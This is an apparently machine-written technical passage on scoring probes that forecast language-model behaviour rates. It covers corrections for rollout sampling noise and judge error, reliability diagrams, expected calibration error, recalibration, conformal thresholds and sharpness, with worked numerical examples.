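| 40 | 50 | 0.055 | 0.07 |

More prompts are better for averages over the population, and more rollouts per prompt are better for statements about a particular prompt. The prompts also need to differ from one another. *PRISM* used 2,560 responses from each model in one test, but they came from only 16 scenarios.

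Labels that each come from one rollout can be enough to train a probe with a strictly proper score. Using more rollouts per label reduces the noise but doesn't change what the probe would learn from unlimited data.

### Removing sampling noise from squared error

Let ȳ be the share of K rollouts that show the behavior. To compare a forecast p with ȳ instead of with θ, write the difference as

p − ȳ = (p − θ) − (ȳ − θ).

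Squaring gives (p − θ)², (ȳ − θ)² and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because ȳ equals θ on average. The middle term averages to the variance of ȳ, which is θ(1 − θ)/K for independent rollouts. Therefore

E[(p − ȳ)²] = (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)/K.

This step fails if the probe was trained on the same rollouts that the evaluator uses for scoring. The probe's forecasts may then follow the noise in ȳ, and its error will look too small.

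The noise term contains θ, which nobody knows, but the rollouts supply an estimate. The expected value of ȳ(1 − ȳ) is

E[ȳ] − E[ȳ²] = θ − θ² − θ(1 − θ)/K = θ(1 − θ)(K − 1)/K.

Dividing by K − 1 leaves exactly the noise term. The corrected squared error for one prompt is therefore

(p − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(K − 1),

and its expected value is (p − θ)². The formula needs K of at least 2, since it would otherwise divide by zero.

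In the running example, the average noise term is 0.09/10 = 0.009:

| Forecast compared with | Mean squared error | Part due to sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Share of 10 rollouts | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Share of 10 rollouts, corrected | 0.036 | 0 |

The corrected value can be negative for a single prompt. If a probe forecasts 0.5 and five of ten rollouts show the behavior, the result is 0 − 0.25/9 = −0.028. An evaluator should keep these negative values because replacing them with zero would raise the average.

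The correction subtracts the same amount from the error of every probe scored on the same rollouts, so it preserves their ranking but changes the relative size of an improvement. If a second probe had a true error of 0.018, half that of the first, the uncorrected errors would be 0.045 for the first probe and 0.027 for the second, a reduction of 40 percent instead of 50.

### When the variability belongs in the score

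Whether to subtract the variability of rollouts depends on what the probe forecasts. If the target is θ, the chance result of ten particular rollouts is noise. If the target is the next response a user will see, that response is itself uncertain, so 0.126 is the right score to report. Subtracting 0.090 from it would give a score for forecasting θ instead.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the two scores differ by exactly the average variance of the outcomes. They also compare two ways to forecast the chance that a model will answer a mathematics question correctly at least once in k attempts. The first uses the result of a single sampled answer, 0 or 1, as the success rate. The second uses a probe trained on success rates. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error of the single-answer forecast rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64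 attempts, while the probe's fell from 0.047 to 0.013.

The single-outcome forecaster did badly because one outcome, even if known perfectly, is poor evidence about many future ones. A model with a success rate of 0.3 on a question usually gets it wrong on one attempt but almost always gets it right at least once in 64.

### Absolute error and noisy labels

No equally simple subtraction works for mean absolute error. If θ = 0.5 and K = 10, a probe that forecasts exactly 0.5 has an expected absolute error of 0.12 against the observed share. If K = 30, the expected error is 0.07. Kortukov and colleagues reported errors of 0.1 to 0.2 for their three free-form behaviors. Sampling noise could account for a considerable part of that, depending on how many prefixes had rates near 0.5.

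Noise can also give the worse of two forecasts a lower absolute error. For example, if θ = 0.05 and K = 10, none of the ten rollouts shows the behavior about 60 percent of the time.

| Forecast | Distance from θ | Expected absolute error against ȳ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

The forecast of 0 has the lower error even though the other forecast is exactly right. This may bear on a result from Subhnil and colleagues, who trained a probe on the rollout rates at each step of a solution and found that its mean absolute error was higher than that of always forecasting 0. They took this as evidence that the probe's values were inaccurate. But most steps had 8 rollouts, and with that many, even a perfect probe would have a higher mean absolute error (0.066) than a constant forecast of 0 (0.050) wherever the true rate was 0.05. Squared error would have given a clearer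 answer.

Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove a general version of this point for economic forecasts. They ask which scores give the same expected difference between two forecasts when an unbiased but noisy measurement replaces the true value. Squared error has this property because the difference (p₁ − ȳ)² − (p₂ − ȳ)² equals p₁² − p₂² − 2ȳ(p₁ − p₂), which is linear in ȳ, so the noise averages out. The difference between two log scores is also linear in ȳ, but absolute error lacks the property. They also show that more precise measurements make it easier to detect a real difference between forecasters, which is a reason to collect more rollouts even when the expected score difference is unaffected by noise.

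### Small contrasts and labels with thresholds

Noise matters just as much when someone compares two prefixes directly. Take the two opening sentences from Kortukov and colleagues, with compliance rates of 70 and 40 percent. With 10 rollouts from each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.21,

so the gap of 0.30 is only 1.4 standard errors. With the 30 rollouts that their appendix lists, it would be 2.4. Even the larger figure overstates the evidence if they picked the pair from many candidates because it showed a striking contrast.

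Labels that depend on a threshold can need even more rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step at which an incorrect solution became unrecoverable, defined as the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 0.1 for the rest of the solution. They estimated the rate from 8 rollouts at about every second step, then repeated some of the estimates with 16. Agreement with labels from a deeper search was 0.638 with 8 rollouts and 0.754 with 16.

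They also built a second collection with half as many rollouts per step. The two collections shared 815 solutions that were labeled in the smaller one as becoming unrecoverable partway through. In the larger collection, 84 of these, about one in ten, had a different failure type. Most of the 84 were labeled there as cases where the model had no realistic chance from the start.

The definition makes such errors likely because it uses the highest of many noisy estimates, which tends to be one that noise has inflated. Suppose that ten steps all have a true success rate of 0.05 and an evaluator samples 8 independent rollouts from each. A single success gives a step an estimated rate of 0.125, which is above the threshold. There is a 98 percent chance that at least one of the ten steps crosses it, so the solution would nearly always look recoverable at some point. Averaging the estimates over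 steps would reduce the noise.

### How noise lowers correlations

Sampling noise also weakens the correlation between forecasts and observed rates. Write ȳ = θ + e, where e is the noise. If the forecasts are unrelated to e, their covariance with ȳ is the same as their covariance with θ. The variance of ȳ is larger, however, because it includes the noise. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

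corr(p, ȳ) = corr(p, θ) × √R, where R = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/K).

R is the share of the variance in the observed rates that comes from real differences between prompts. In the running example with 10 rollouts per prompt, R = 0.12/0.129 = 0.93, so a perfect probe would have a correlation of 0.96 with the observed rates. With one rollout per prompt, its correlation would be 0.76.

The same effect occurs in climate science. Bellprat, Massonnet and colleagues, in *Uncertainty propagation in observational references to climate model scales*, found that errors in measured sea-surface temperatures systematically lower the apparent skill of seasonal forecasts, as measured by correlation.

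The formula is relevant to a result from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained linear probes to forecast GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on questions from a secondary-school mathematics competition. As the model's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, the Spearman correlation between forecasts and observed rates fell from 0.58 to 0.50 to 0.40. They concluded that reasoning makes the model's chance of success harder to read from its activations. But each observed rate came from only five answers, so the correlation may have fallen because the noise in those rates grew relative to the real differences between questions.

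A rough calculation shows how much the noise would have to grow. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation. The model's accuracy on these questions was 0.84 at high effort, up from 0.60 at low effort. If the average success rate at high effort was also 0.84, the total variance of a single outcome was 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134. The only unknown is how much of that variance came from differences between questions. The calculation assumes that the labels at low effort had no noise and that the probe was equally good at both levels, which favors the noise explanation.

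| Standard deviation of success rates across questions, high effort | √R with K = 5 | Correlation expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 0.145 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Noise could explain the whole fall only if the model's success rates at high effort were similar across questions, with hardly any questions that it nearly always got wrong. That seems unlikely because competition questions vary widely in difficulty, so noise probably explains only part of the fall. Random variation in which questions were chosen explains little, since the test set had 2,975 of them.

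Other results from the same experiment are mixed evidence on whether noisy labels caused the drop. If they did, every forecasting method should have lost about the same proportion of its correlation. Two simple baselines that used only the text of the question fell to 0.60 and 0.63 of their starting values, similar to the linear probe's 0.69, but the same pattern would also appear if success became harder to predict by any method. A small neural network fell from 0.44 to 0.11, far more than a common noise factor can explain.

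The stored answers could narrow this down without new rollouts. The average of ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(K − 1) estimates the noise variance, and dividing it by the variance of ȳ gives an estimate of 1 − R. Dividing each correlation by √R would then make the correlations comparable across the three effort levels. It would also allow a fairer comparison with the smaller Qwen models, whose rates came from 50 answers per question.

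### Corrected scores from weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have a more general theory for scoring against imperfect observations. In *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, Ferro (2017) points out that a proper score rewards the best forecast of whatever the evaluator observes. If the observations contain errors, a forecaster who predicts the errors can score better than one who predicts the truth. A change in observation quality can also hide a real change in forecast quality.

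Ferro's remedy is to replace the ordinary score s₀ with a corrected score s that has the right average. If X is the truth and Y the observation, the corrected score must satisfy

E[s(p, Y) | X = x] = s₀(p, x) for every possible truth x.

The evaluator needs to know how observations arise from the truth, but not how common each true value is. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) works through the case of a measurement with normally distributed error of variance ω². The corrected log score subtracts ω² from the squared distance between the observation and the center of the forecast. The correction for rollouts has the same form, with θ as the truth, ȳ as the observation and ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(K − 1) as the estimated noise variance.

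Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, reverse the direction of the calculation. Their score is

s(p, y) = E[s₀(p, X) | Y = y],

the ordinary score averaged over all the truths that could have produced the observation, each weighted by its probability. The evaluator must therefore also know the distribution of truths in the population. In return, the score varies less from case to case. Naveau and Bessac prove that its variance is never larger than that of Ferro's score, while its average over the population is the same.

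In the running example, suppose the evaluator knows that every prompt has a rate of 0, 0.5 or 1. A prompt with three positive rollouts in ten must then have a rate of 0.5. If the probe forecast 0.5, the method of Bessac and Naveau gives an error of exactly 0. The correction in Ferro's style gives 0.04 − 0.21/9 = 0.017 for this prompt and −0.028 for a prompt with five positive rollouts. Its errors average to 0 only over many such prompts.

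This extra knowledge can mislead the evaluator when the prompts change, though. If the evaluator applies the same three rates to a new set of prompts whose rates are all 0.3, a perfect forecast of 0.3 will look wrong by 0.2 on every prompt with mixed outcomes. Ferro's condition holds separately for each true rate, so the correction based on it stays right on average when the mix of prompts changes. It is the safer default for ordinary sampling noise, because independent rollouts follow a known distribution and few evaluators know the true spread of behavior rates.

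### Judge error

More rollouts reduce sampling noise but do nothing about a judge that makes the same kind of mistake every time. Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of rollouts with the behavior that the judge marks as 1, and specificity is the share of rollouts without it that the judge marks as 0. The rate that the judge reports is, on average,

q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

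For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the reported rate is 0.284 when θ = 0.30, which is close to the true rate. When θ = 0.01, the reported rate is 0.009 + 0.0198, or about 0.029, nearly three times the true rate. In that case, more than two thirds of the rollouts the judge flags are false alarms.

Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

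which turns 0.0288 back into 0.01. For a rare behavior, it depends heavily on the exact specificity. If the true specificity were 0.975 instead of 0.98, the same reported rate would imply θ = 0.004, and at 0.97 the answer would be negative. Checking 500 harmless rollouts by hand pins down a specificity of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.006, which becomes 0.007 in θ, almost as large as θ itself. To bring that error down to 0.001, the evaluator would need to check about 25,000.

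Ferro's condition also leads to a corrected Brier score. Let a = 1 − specificity be the judge's false-alarm rate, m = 1 − sensitivity its miss rate, and D = 1 − a − m. Solving Ferro's equation for the two possible truths gives

- s(p, 1) = [(1 − a)(1 − p)² − m p²] / D when the judge says 1
- s(p, 0) = [(1 − m)p² − a(1 − p)²] / D when the judge says 0.

For the behavior with θ = 0.01, the correction reverses the ranking of two forecasts:

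| Forecast | Expected Brier score on the judge's labels | Expected corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the true rate) | 0.0283 | 0.0099 |
| 0.029 (the judge's rate) | 0.0280 | 0.0103 |

The corrected score requires known error rates. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* takes these rates from high-quality reference data or expert opinion for weather observations such as pilots' reports of icing and spotters' reports of tornadoes. For language models, the equivalent source is a sample of rollouts that careful people label independently of the judge.

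It also assumes that, given the true label, the judge's mistakes are independent of the forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) notes that this assumption generally fails when the event is defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity. Temperatures just above a record are easy to misclassify, and forecasts of them tend to be uncertain. Flattery and refusal also come in degrees, so a judge will probably make most of its mistakes on borderline responses, and a probe may give intermediate forecasts for the prompts that produce them.

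The weather study therefore also estimated error rates separately for ten ranges of the forecast. The resulting score is still right on average, but it is no longer proper, and it becomes unreliable when D falls below 0.05. To do this for a probe, an evaluator needs hand-checked rollouts from the whole range of forecasts, including the low forecasts where flagged rollouts are scarce.

If the judge's errors are independent across rollouts, the evaluator can correct for sampling noise and judge error together. The estimate of θ becomes (ȳ − a)/D, and the amount to subtract from its squared distance to the forecast becomes ȳ(1 − ȳ) / ((K − 1)D²). Judge error adds noise as well as bias. With 10 rollouts and θ = 0.01, the standard error of the estimated rate rises from 0.03 with a perfect judge to 0.06 with this one.

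Errors that all rollouts of a prompt share are harder to deal with. The grader that Subhnil and colleagues used marked some correct answers wrong because the model answered "true" where the reference was "yes", or because the reference was coded as a letter. A problem with a faulty reference can look impossible however many times the model solves it. Fixing these labels changed their figures only slightly, and the most affected one fell from 0.797 to 0.779.

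Shared errors can make an average much less certain. Bellprat and colleagues averaged sea-surface temperatures over a month and a large region of the Pacific, with an uncertainty of 0.22 degrees at each point. The uncertainty of the average was 0.007 degrees if errors were similar only within about 100 kilometers and one day, but 0.076 degrees, about eleven times as large, if they were similar over 1,000 kilometers and ten days. Similarly, ten rollouts that a judge misreads for the same reason provide little more information than one, so an evaluator should spread hand checks over many prompts instead of checking many rollouts from a few.

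## Checking calibration

With labels in hand, an evaluator can compare the probe's probabilities with how often the behavior occurs. A probe is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.30, the behavior occurs 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other forecast p:

Pr[B = 1 | forecast = p] = p.

This is a condition on the average behavior rate θ of the cases that share a forecast, not on each case.

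### Building a reliability diagram

The usual check is a graph known as a reliability diagram, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) traces back to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. An evaluator draws one in three steps:

1. Sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. In each bin, compute the average forecast and the share of outcomes that show the behavior.
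3. Plot the observed share against the average forecast.

If the probe is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Some diagrams, such as those on the US weather agency NOAA's page *Probability Verification*, place each point at the middle of its bin instead, which can mislead when the behavior is rare. If every forecast in the lowest bin is 0.01 and the behavior occurs 1 percent of the time, the point appears at a forecast of 0.05, and the probe seems to overstate the risk.

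Suppose that the probe in the running example gives only three different forecasts:

| Forecast | Prompts with θ = 0 | Prompts with θ = 0.5 | Prompts with θ = 1 | Average θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 12 | 48 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 0.80 |

These forecasts give the Brier score of 0.126, and their average is 0.30, the same as the base rate. But the probe is somewhat overconfident. Its two lower forecasts are too low and its highest is too high, so the points form a line flatter than the diagonal. Other faults produce other shapes:

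| Shape of the curve | What it means |
|---|---|
| Flatter than the diagonal | Overconfidence: forecasts are too extreme |
| Steeper than the diagonal | Underconfidence: forecasts are too close to the middle |
| Above the diagonal throughout | The probe understates the behavior |
| Below the diagonal throughout | The probe overstates the behavior |
| Horizontal, at the base rate | The forecasts carry no information about the behavior |

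A histogram under the diagram shows how many forecasts fall in each bin. For a rare behavior, nearly all of them may be in the lowest bin, and a point at 0.9 that looks badly calibrated may come from only three prompts.

### Telling miscalibration from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated probe will have points off the diagonal, because each observed share comes from a limited number of outcomes. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, therefore added consistency bars, which show how far each point could plausibly stray by chance. *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function for the statistics language R, computes them as follows:

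1. Draw a new set of forecasts at random from the original ones, with replacement.
2. For each forecast p, generate an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability p.
3. Compute the share of 1s in each bin.
4. Repeat this 500 times, and draw a bar in each bin from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the shares.

A point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration, but weak evidence if the diagram has many bins. With ten bins, even a calibrated probe has about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one such point.

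The artificial outcomes are independent, but real outcomes may be correlated. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen showed in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (2010) that correlation between successive wind forecasts pushes points further from the diagonal, so bars that ignore it are too narrow. They thought independence might be acceptable for yes-or-no events, because the occasions with any given forecast are often scattered over time. That reasoning doesn't apply to rollouts, because all ten rollouts of a prompt share one forecast and land in the same bin.

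Sampling noise does not move the expected curve. It averages to zero whatever the forecast was, so the observed share in a bin has the same expected value as the average θ. The noise only makes each point less certain. For a bin of n randomly chosen prompts with K rollouts each, the variance of the observed share is

[variance of θ within the bin + average θ(1 − θ) / K] / n.

For the 40 prompts with a forecast of 0.90, the variance is (0.06 + 0.10/10)/40 = 0.00175, so the standard error is 0.042. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent would give a standard error of 0.02, less than half as much. Increasing the rollouts from 10 to 100 per prompt would only reduce the standard error to 0.039.

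An evaluator who computes consistency bars the standard way from all 400 outcomes makes this mistake. The bar at 0.90 would run from about 0.87 to 0.93, whereas with one rollout per prompt it would run from about 0.80 to 0.98. The evaluator can instead compute the bars from one rollout per prompt, or resample whole prompts, with all their rollouts, and draw an interval around the observed share. Here that interval would be roughly 0.72 to 0.88, which excludes 0.90, so the overconfidence is probably real.

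Judge error, by contrast, moves the curve itself. With the judge from the previous section (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98), the reported rate is 0.02 + 0.88θ. A perfectly calibrated probe would then look overconfident, because its forecasts of 0.90 would correspond to an observed share of 0.81. The evaluator should correct the observed shares for judge error before drawing the diagram.

### Letting the data choose the bins

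The choice of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different curves. The curves were still unstable when the bins held equal numbers of forecasts.

Their alternative, called CORP, assumes only that the behavior does not become less frequent as the forecast rises. It uses isotonic regression, which sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbors whenever their observed shares are in the wrong order. Suppose that six prompts, sorted from the lowest forecast to the highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the two are merged into a group with a share of 1/2. The fourth outcome, 0, is lower than 1/2, so it joins the group and lowers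 the share to 1/3. The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, which never decreases.

Each merged group serves as a bin, so the evaluator has no settings to choose, and two people with the same data will draw the same diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues also show that the curve approaches the true one as the data grow. They offer consistency bands around the diagonal, which show where the curve would lie if the probe were calibrated, and confidence bands around the estimated curve, which show where the true one may lie. Both kinds of band assume that cases are independent, or at least that their order doesn't matter, so rollouts from one prompt need the same care as before.

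CORP assumes that the calibration curve never falls. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, argue that this is reasonable for models trained with the log score, provided that the test cases resemble the training cases. But the cases a probe scores after deployment may be quite different. For example, a deception probe might give its highest forecasts to fiction about liars, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone by writing it. The true curve would then drop at the top end, while CORP would draw a flat line there. An ordinary binned diagram could show the drop, so it is worth drawing both.

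### Expected calibration error

Papers on machine learning usually reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between forecast and observed share, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in bin b − observed share in bin b|.

With the true rates, the example probe has gaps of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 in groups of 100, 60 and 40 prompts, so its ECE is (1 + 3 + 4)/200 = 0.04.

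Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 0.62 and the other half are 0.68, but the behavior occurs in 72 percent of the first half and 58 percent of the second. The average forecast and the observed share are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every forecast is off by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 images and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins.

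Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they contain fewer cases and a chance gap in either direction counts as error. At a true rate of 0.5, a calibrated probe has these average gaps:

| Independent outcomes in the bin | Average gap by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 |

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that its expected calibration error (ECE), computed with 15 bins and 200 cases, was routinely large even though the true error was zero. This bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it can hide improvements in calibration. They also used ECE to choose among three methods of correcting the probabilities of ten image classifiers, and found the best method for only three of them. They found it for seven when they used a version of ECE that puts the same number of cases in each bin and uses as many bins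 as possible without the observed frequency falling from one bin to the next.

Part of the bias is easy to remove if the evaluator squares the gaps. For a bin with n independent outcomes and observed share ȳ, Kumar and colleagues subtract ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) from the squared gap, a correction from meteorology with the same form as the earlier one for a prompt with K rollouts. When a bin contains several rollouts per prompt, the evaluator should instead subtract the variance of the prompts' observed shares divided by the number of prompts. Absolute gaps have no such exact correction, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes an approximate one that estimates the bias by simulation. It also states that tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often.

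*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the best possible correction to a probe's probabilities would improve its score, which requires no bins. In the running example, replacing the forecasts 0.03, 0.35 and 0.90 with 0.04, 0.40 and 0.80 lowers the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.1232, so the squared calibration error is 0.0028. In practice, the evaluator fits the correction on some cases and measures the improvement on others. An imperfect correction improves the score less than the best one would, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas the ordinary ECE tends to be too high. The method also extends to absolute gaps and can split the total error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

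The remaining fault is that ECE measures only calibration, and no estimator can fix that. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, point out that a model that ignores its input and always gives the overall frequencies is calibrated. A probe that forecast 0.30 for all 200 prompts would have an ECE of 0, better than the example probe's 0.04, but a much worse Brier score (0.21 against 0.126). A probe also needs resolution, the ability to give different forecasts to cases that turn out differently.

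### A probe that kept its ranking and lost its calibration

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a probe's calibration with that of the model's own stated confidence. They asked two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, and sampled ten responses to each question. The models had to reason first, then give an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. A linear probe read the activations at the last token before the answer and forecast whether the answer would be correct. Because the probe had access to the whole chain of reasoning, its task was easier than forecasting from the prompt.

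The researchers trained the probe on 10,000 other questions from just one of the sets, TriviaQA. Another language model graded the answers, and a human check of 200 cases found one clear grading error. For Qwen3-14B, the results were as follows, with a later test on mathematics problems (MATH-500) in the last row:

| Questions | Share correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, probe |
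|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.27 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 0.44 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.07 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, the two models' stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE 5 to 38 times the probe's. The probe's results are less impressive on SimpleQA-Verified, where the average gap of 0.075 is larger than the share of correct answers. ECE also depends on sample size. The TriviaQA ECE of 0.015 comes from 10,000 responses, and when Xi and colleagues recomputed it on ten random samples of 500, it ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. The Brier score and AUROC changed much less.

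On MATH-500, the same probe still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well (AUROC 0.86), but its ECE rose to 0.40. The model answered 94 percent of the scored problems correctly, so this error must come mainly from forecasts that were too low. If all of it did, the average forecast was about 0.55. The probe could still pick out the most doubtful solutions for review, but its forecasts would greatly overstate how many were wrong.

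The stated confidence had the opposite combination, a low ECE of 0.045 and an AUROC of only 0.64. The model was nearly always right, so its high confidence was nearly always justified. As Xi and colleagues say, the test therefore does not show that the model had stopped being overconfident.

The paper attributes the probe's failure to the rise in the model's accuracy, from 73 percent on TriviaQA to 94 percent on MATH-500. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy changed much more on EntityQuestions, where it fell to 27 percent, and the probe's ECE stayed at 0.014. The activations evidently reflected the lower chance of success on EntityQuestions in the same way as on TriviaQA, but their relation to success seems to have changed on mathematics. Evaluators therefore can't tell from base rates alone whether a probe will stay calibrated on a new kind of task, so they need to check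 its calibration there.

### Recalibration

When the ranking is good and the probabilities are wrong, a developer can often correct the probabilities without retraining the probe. Platt scaling takes the probe's raw score z = w · h + b and fits two numbers, a and c, on a fresh set of labeled cases:

p′ = σ(a·z + c).

When a is below 1, it pulls extreme forecasts toward the middle, which reduces overconfidence, and c moves all forecasts up or down. The method fits only two numbers, so it needs few cases but can't correct a curve with a more complicated shape. Isotonic regression, the merging procedure behind CORP, can fit any curve that never falls. It needs more data, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that it gives worse results when the true curve falls somewhere.

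Forecasts corrected with isotonic regression always have zero calibration error on the cases used to fit the correction, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves. Zero error on those cases is therefore no evidence that the correction works, so the evaluator must test it on other cases. All the rollouts of a prompt should go into the same part of the split, or the test will include prompts used to fit the correction.

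Recalibration can't add information that the forecasts lack. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. In the running example, perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score of 0.126 by only 0.0028. Platt scaling with a positive slope a preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They rescaled AI systems' confidence with both methods and used the rescaled confidence to choose between the AI's answer and a human's on safety-related questions. Better calibration did not necessarily help identify errors. Across 260 setups, even the best rule for choosing in each setup was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources.

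A correction may also fail on new tasks. Xi and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which cut its ECE from 0.178 to 0.013. On the other three factual sets, the average ECE was 0.274 with the same correction and 0.294 with Platt scaling. The probe averaged about 0.06 on those sets without any correction. Changing the model can also make an old correction wrong.

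### Calibration within groups

A probe can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for every group of prompts a developer cares about. In the running example, recalibration gives 60 prompts a forecast of 0.40, which matches their average rate. Suppose the 12 prompts that never produce the behavior are in French and the other 48 are in English. The forecast is then 0.40 too high for the French prompts and 0.10 too low for the English ones.

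Moskvichev and Sejdinovic define calibration for a group A by adding it to the condition:

Pr[B = 1 | forecast = p, A] = p.

An evaluator can draw a separate diagram for each language, topic or type of request. Each diagram will contain fewer prompts, so chance will cause larger gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. With enough groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance alone, so it is better to choose a few important groups before seeing the results.

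The strictest version of calibration treats every prompt as its own group and requires p = θ for each one. With repeated rollouts, an evaluator can measure the average squared difference between p and θ using the corrected squared error from the previous section. For the example probe, this error is 0.036, about 13 times the squared calibration error of 0.0028. Most of the probe's error therefore comes from giving the same forecast to prompts with different rates, which an ordinary reliability diagram can't show.

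### What conformal probes promise

Ashok and May's early-warning probes give a forecast only when their confidence passes a threshold, and their statistical guarantee is different from calibration. The approach draws on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee requires the validation cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order.

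The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those where the set is empty and the system gives no forecast. A developer would rather know how often the forecasts it does give are correct. Ashok and May address this by setting the threshold so that at least 90 percent of the forecasts given on validation cases are correct. The standard theorem does not cover this rule, and 90 percent accuracy on validation cases does not ensure the same accuracy on new ones. When the probes forecast whether a model would follow a required JSON format, accuracy fell as low as 84 percent.

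The threshold also depends on which token the probe reads. In the multiple-choice test, probes at the start of the question had near-chance accuracy but were slightly more confident than probes on later tokens, so a threshold chosen at the end of the question would be far too lenient at the start.

Even if the 90 percent figure holds, it can hide poor forecasts of the outcome that matters most. Suppose that a system gives 1,000 forecasts:

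| Forecast | Number given | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model will comply | 900 | 860 (96 percent) |
| The model will refuse | 100 | 40 (40 percent) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90 percent) |

The system meets its target, although most of its refusal warnings are wrong. The developer could set a separate threshold for each outcome, but would need enough confident refusal forecasts in the validation set to estimate their accuracy.

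## Measuring sharpness against what can be predicted at all

A probe that gives all 200 prompts in the running example a probability of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which responses to review because it doesn't distinguish between the prompts. Randomness in the model's sampling limits how well any probe can distinguish them, and an evaluator can measure that limit with repeated rollouts.

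### Sharpness subject to calibration

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used a simulation to show how much a calibration check can miss. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One simulated forecaster knew μ and always gave the correct distribution. Another knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2, and gave that every time.

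The first forecaster's 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 90.0 percent of the time and the second's did so 90.7 percent of the time, so both passed the standard check. But the first forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, and the second's were 4.65.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommended looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and an evaluator can compute it without seeing any outcomes. For a yes-or-no behavior, forecasts are sharp when they are close to 0 or 1. A simple measure is the average of p(1 − p), the variance an outcome would have if its forecast p were correct. Lower values mean sharper forecasts, and the constant forecast of 0.30 has a value of 0.21.

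Calibration has to come first because anyone can make forecasts sharper by rounding them to 0 or 1. Among calibrated probes, the sharper one by this measure always has the better expected Brier score, because if the behavior occurs with frequency p whenever the forecast is p, the expected score of those cases is p(1 − p).

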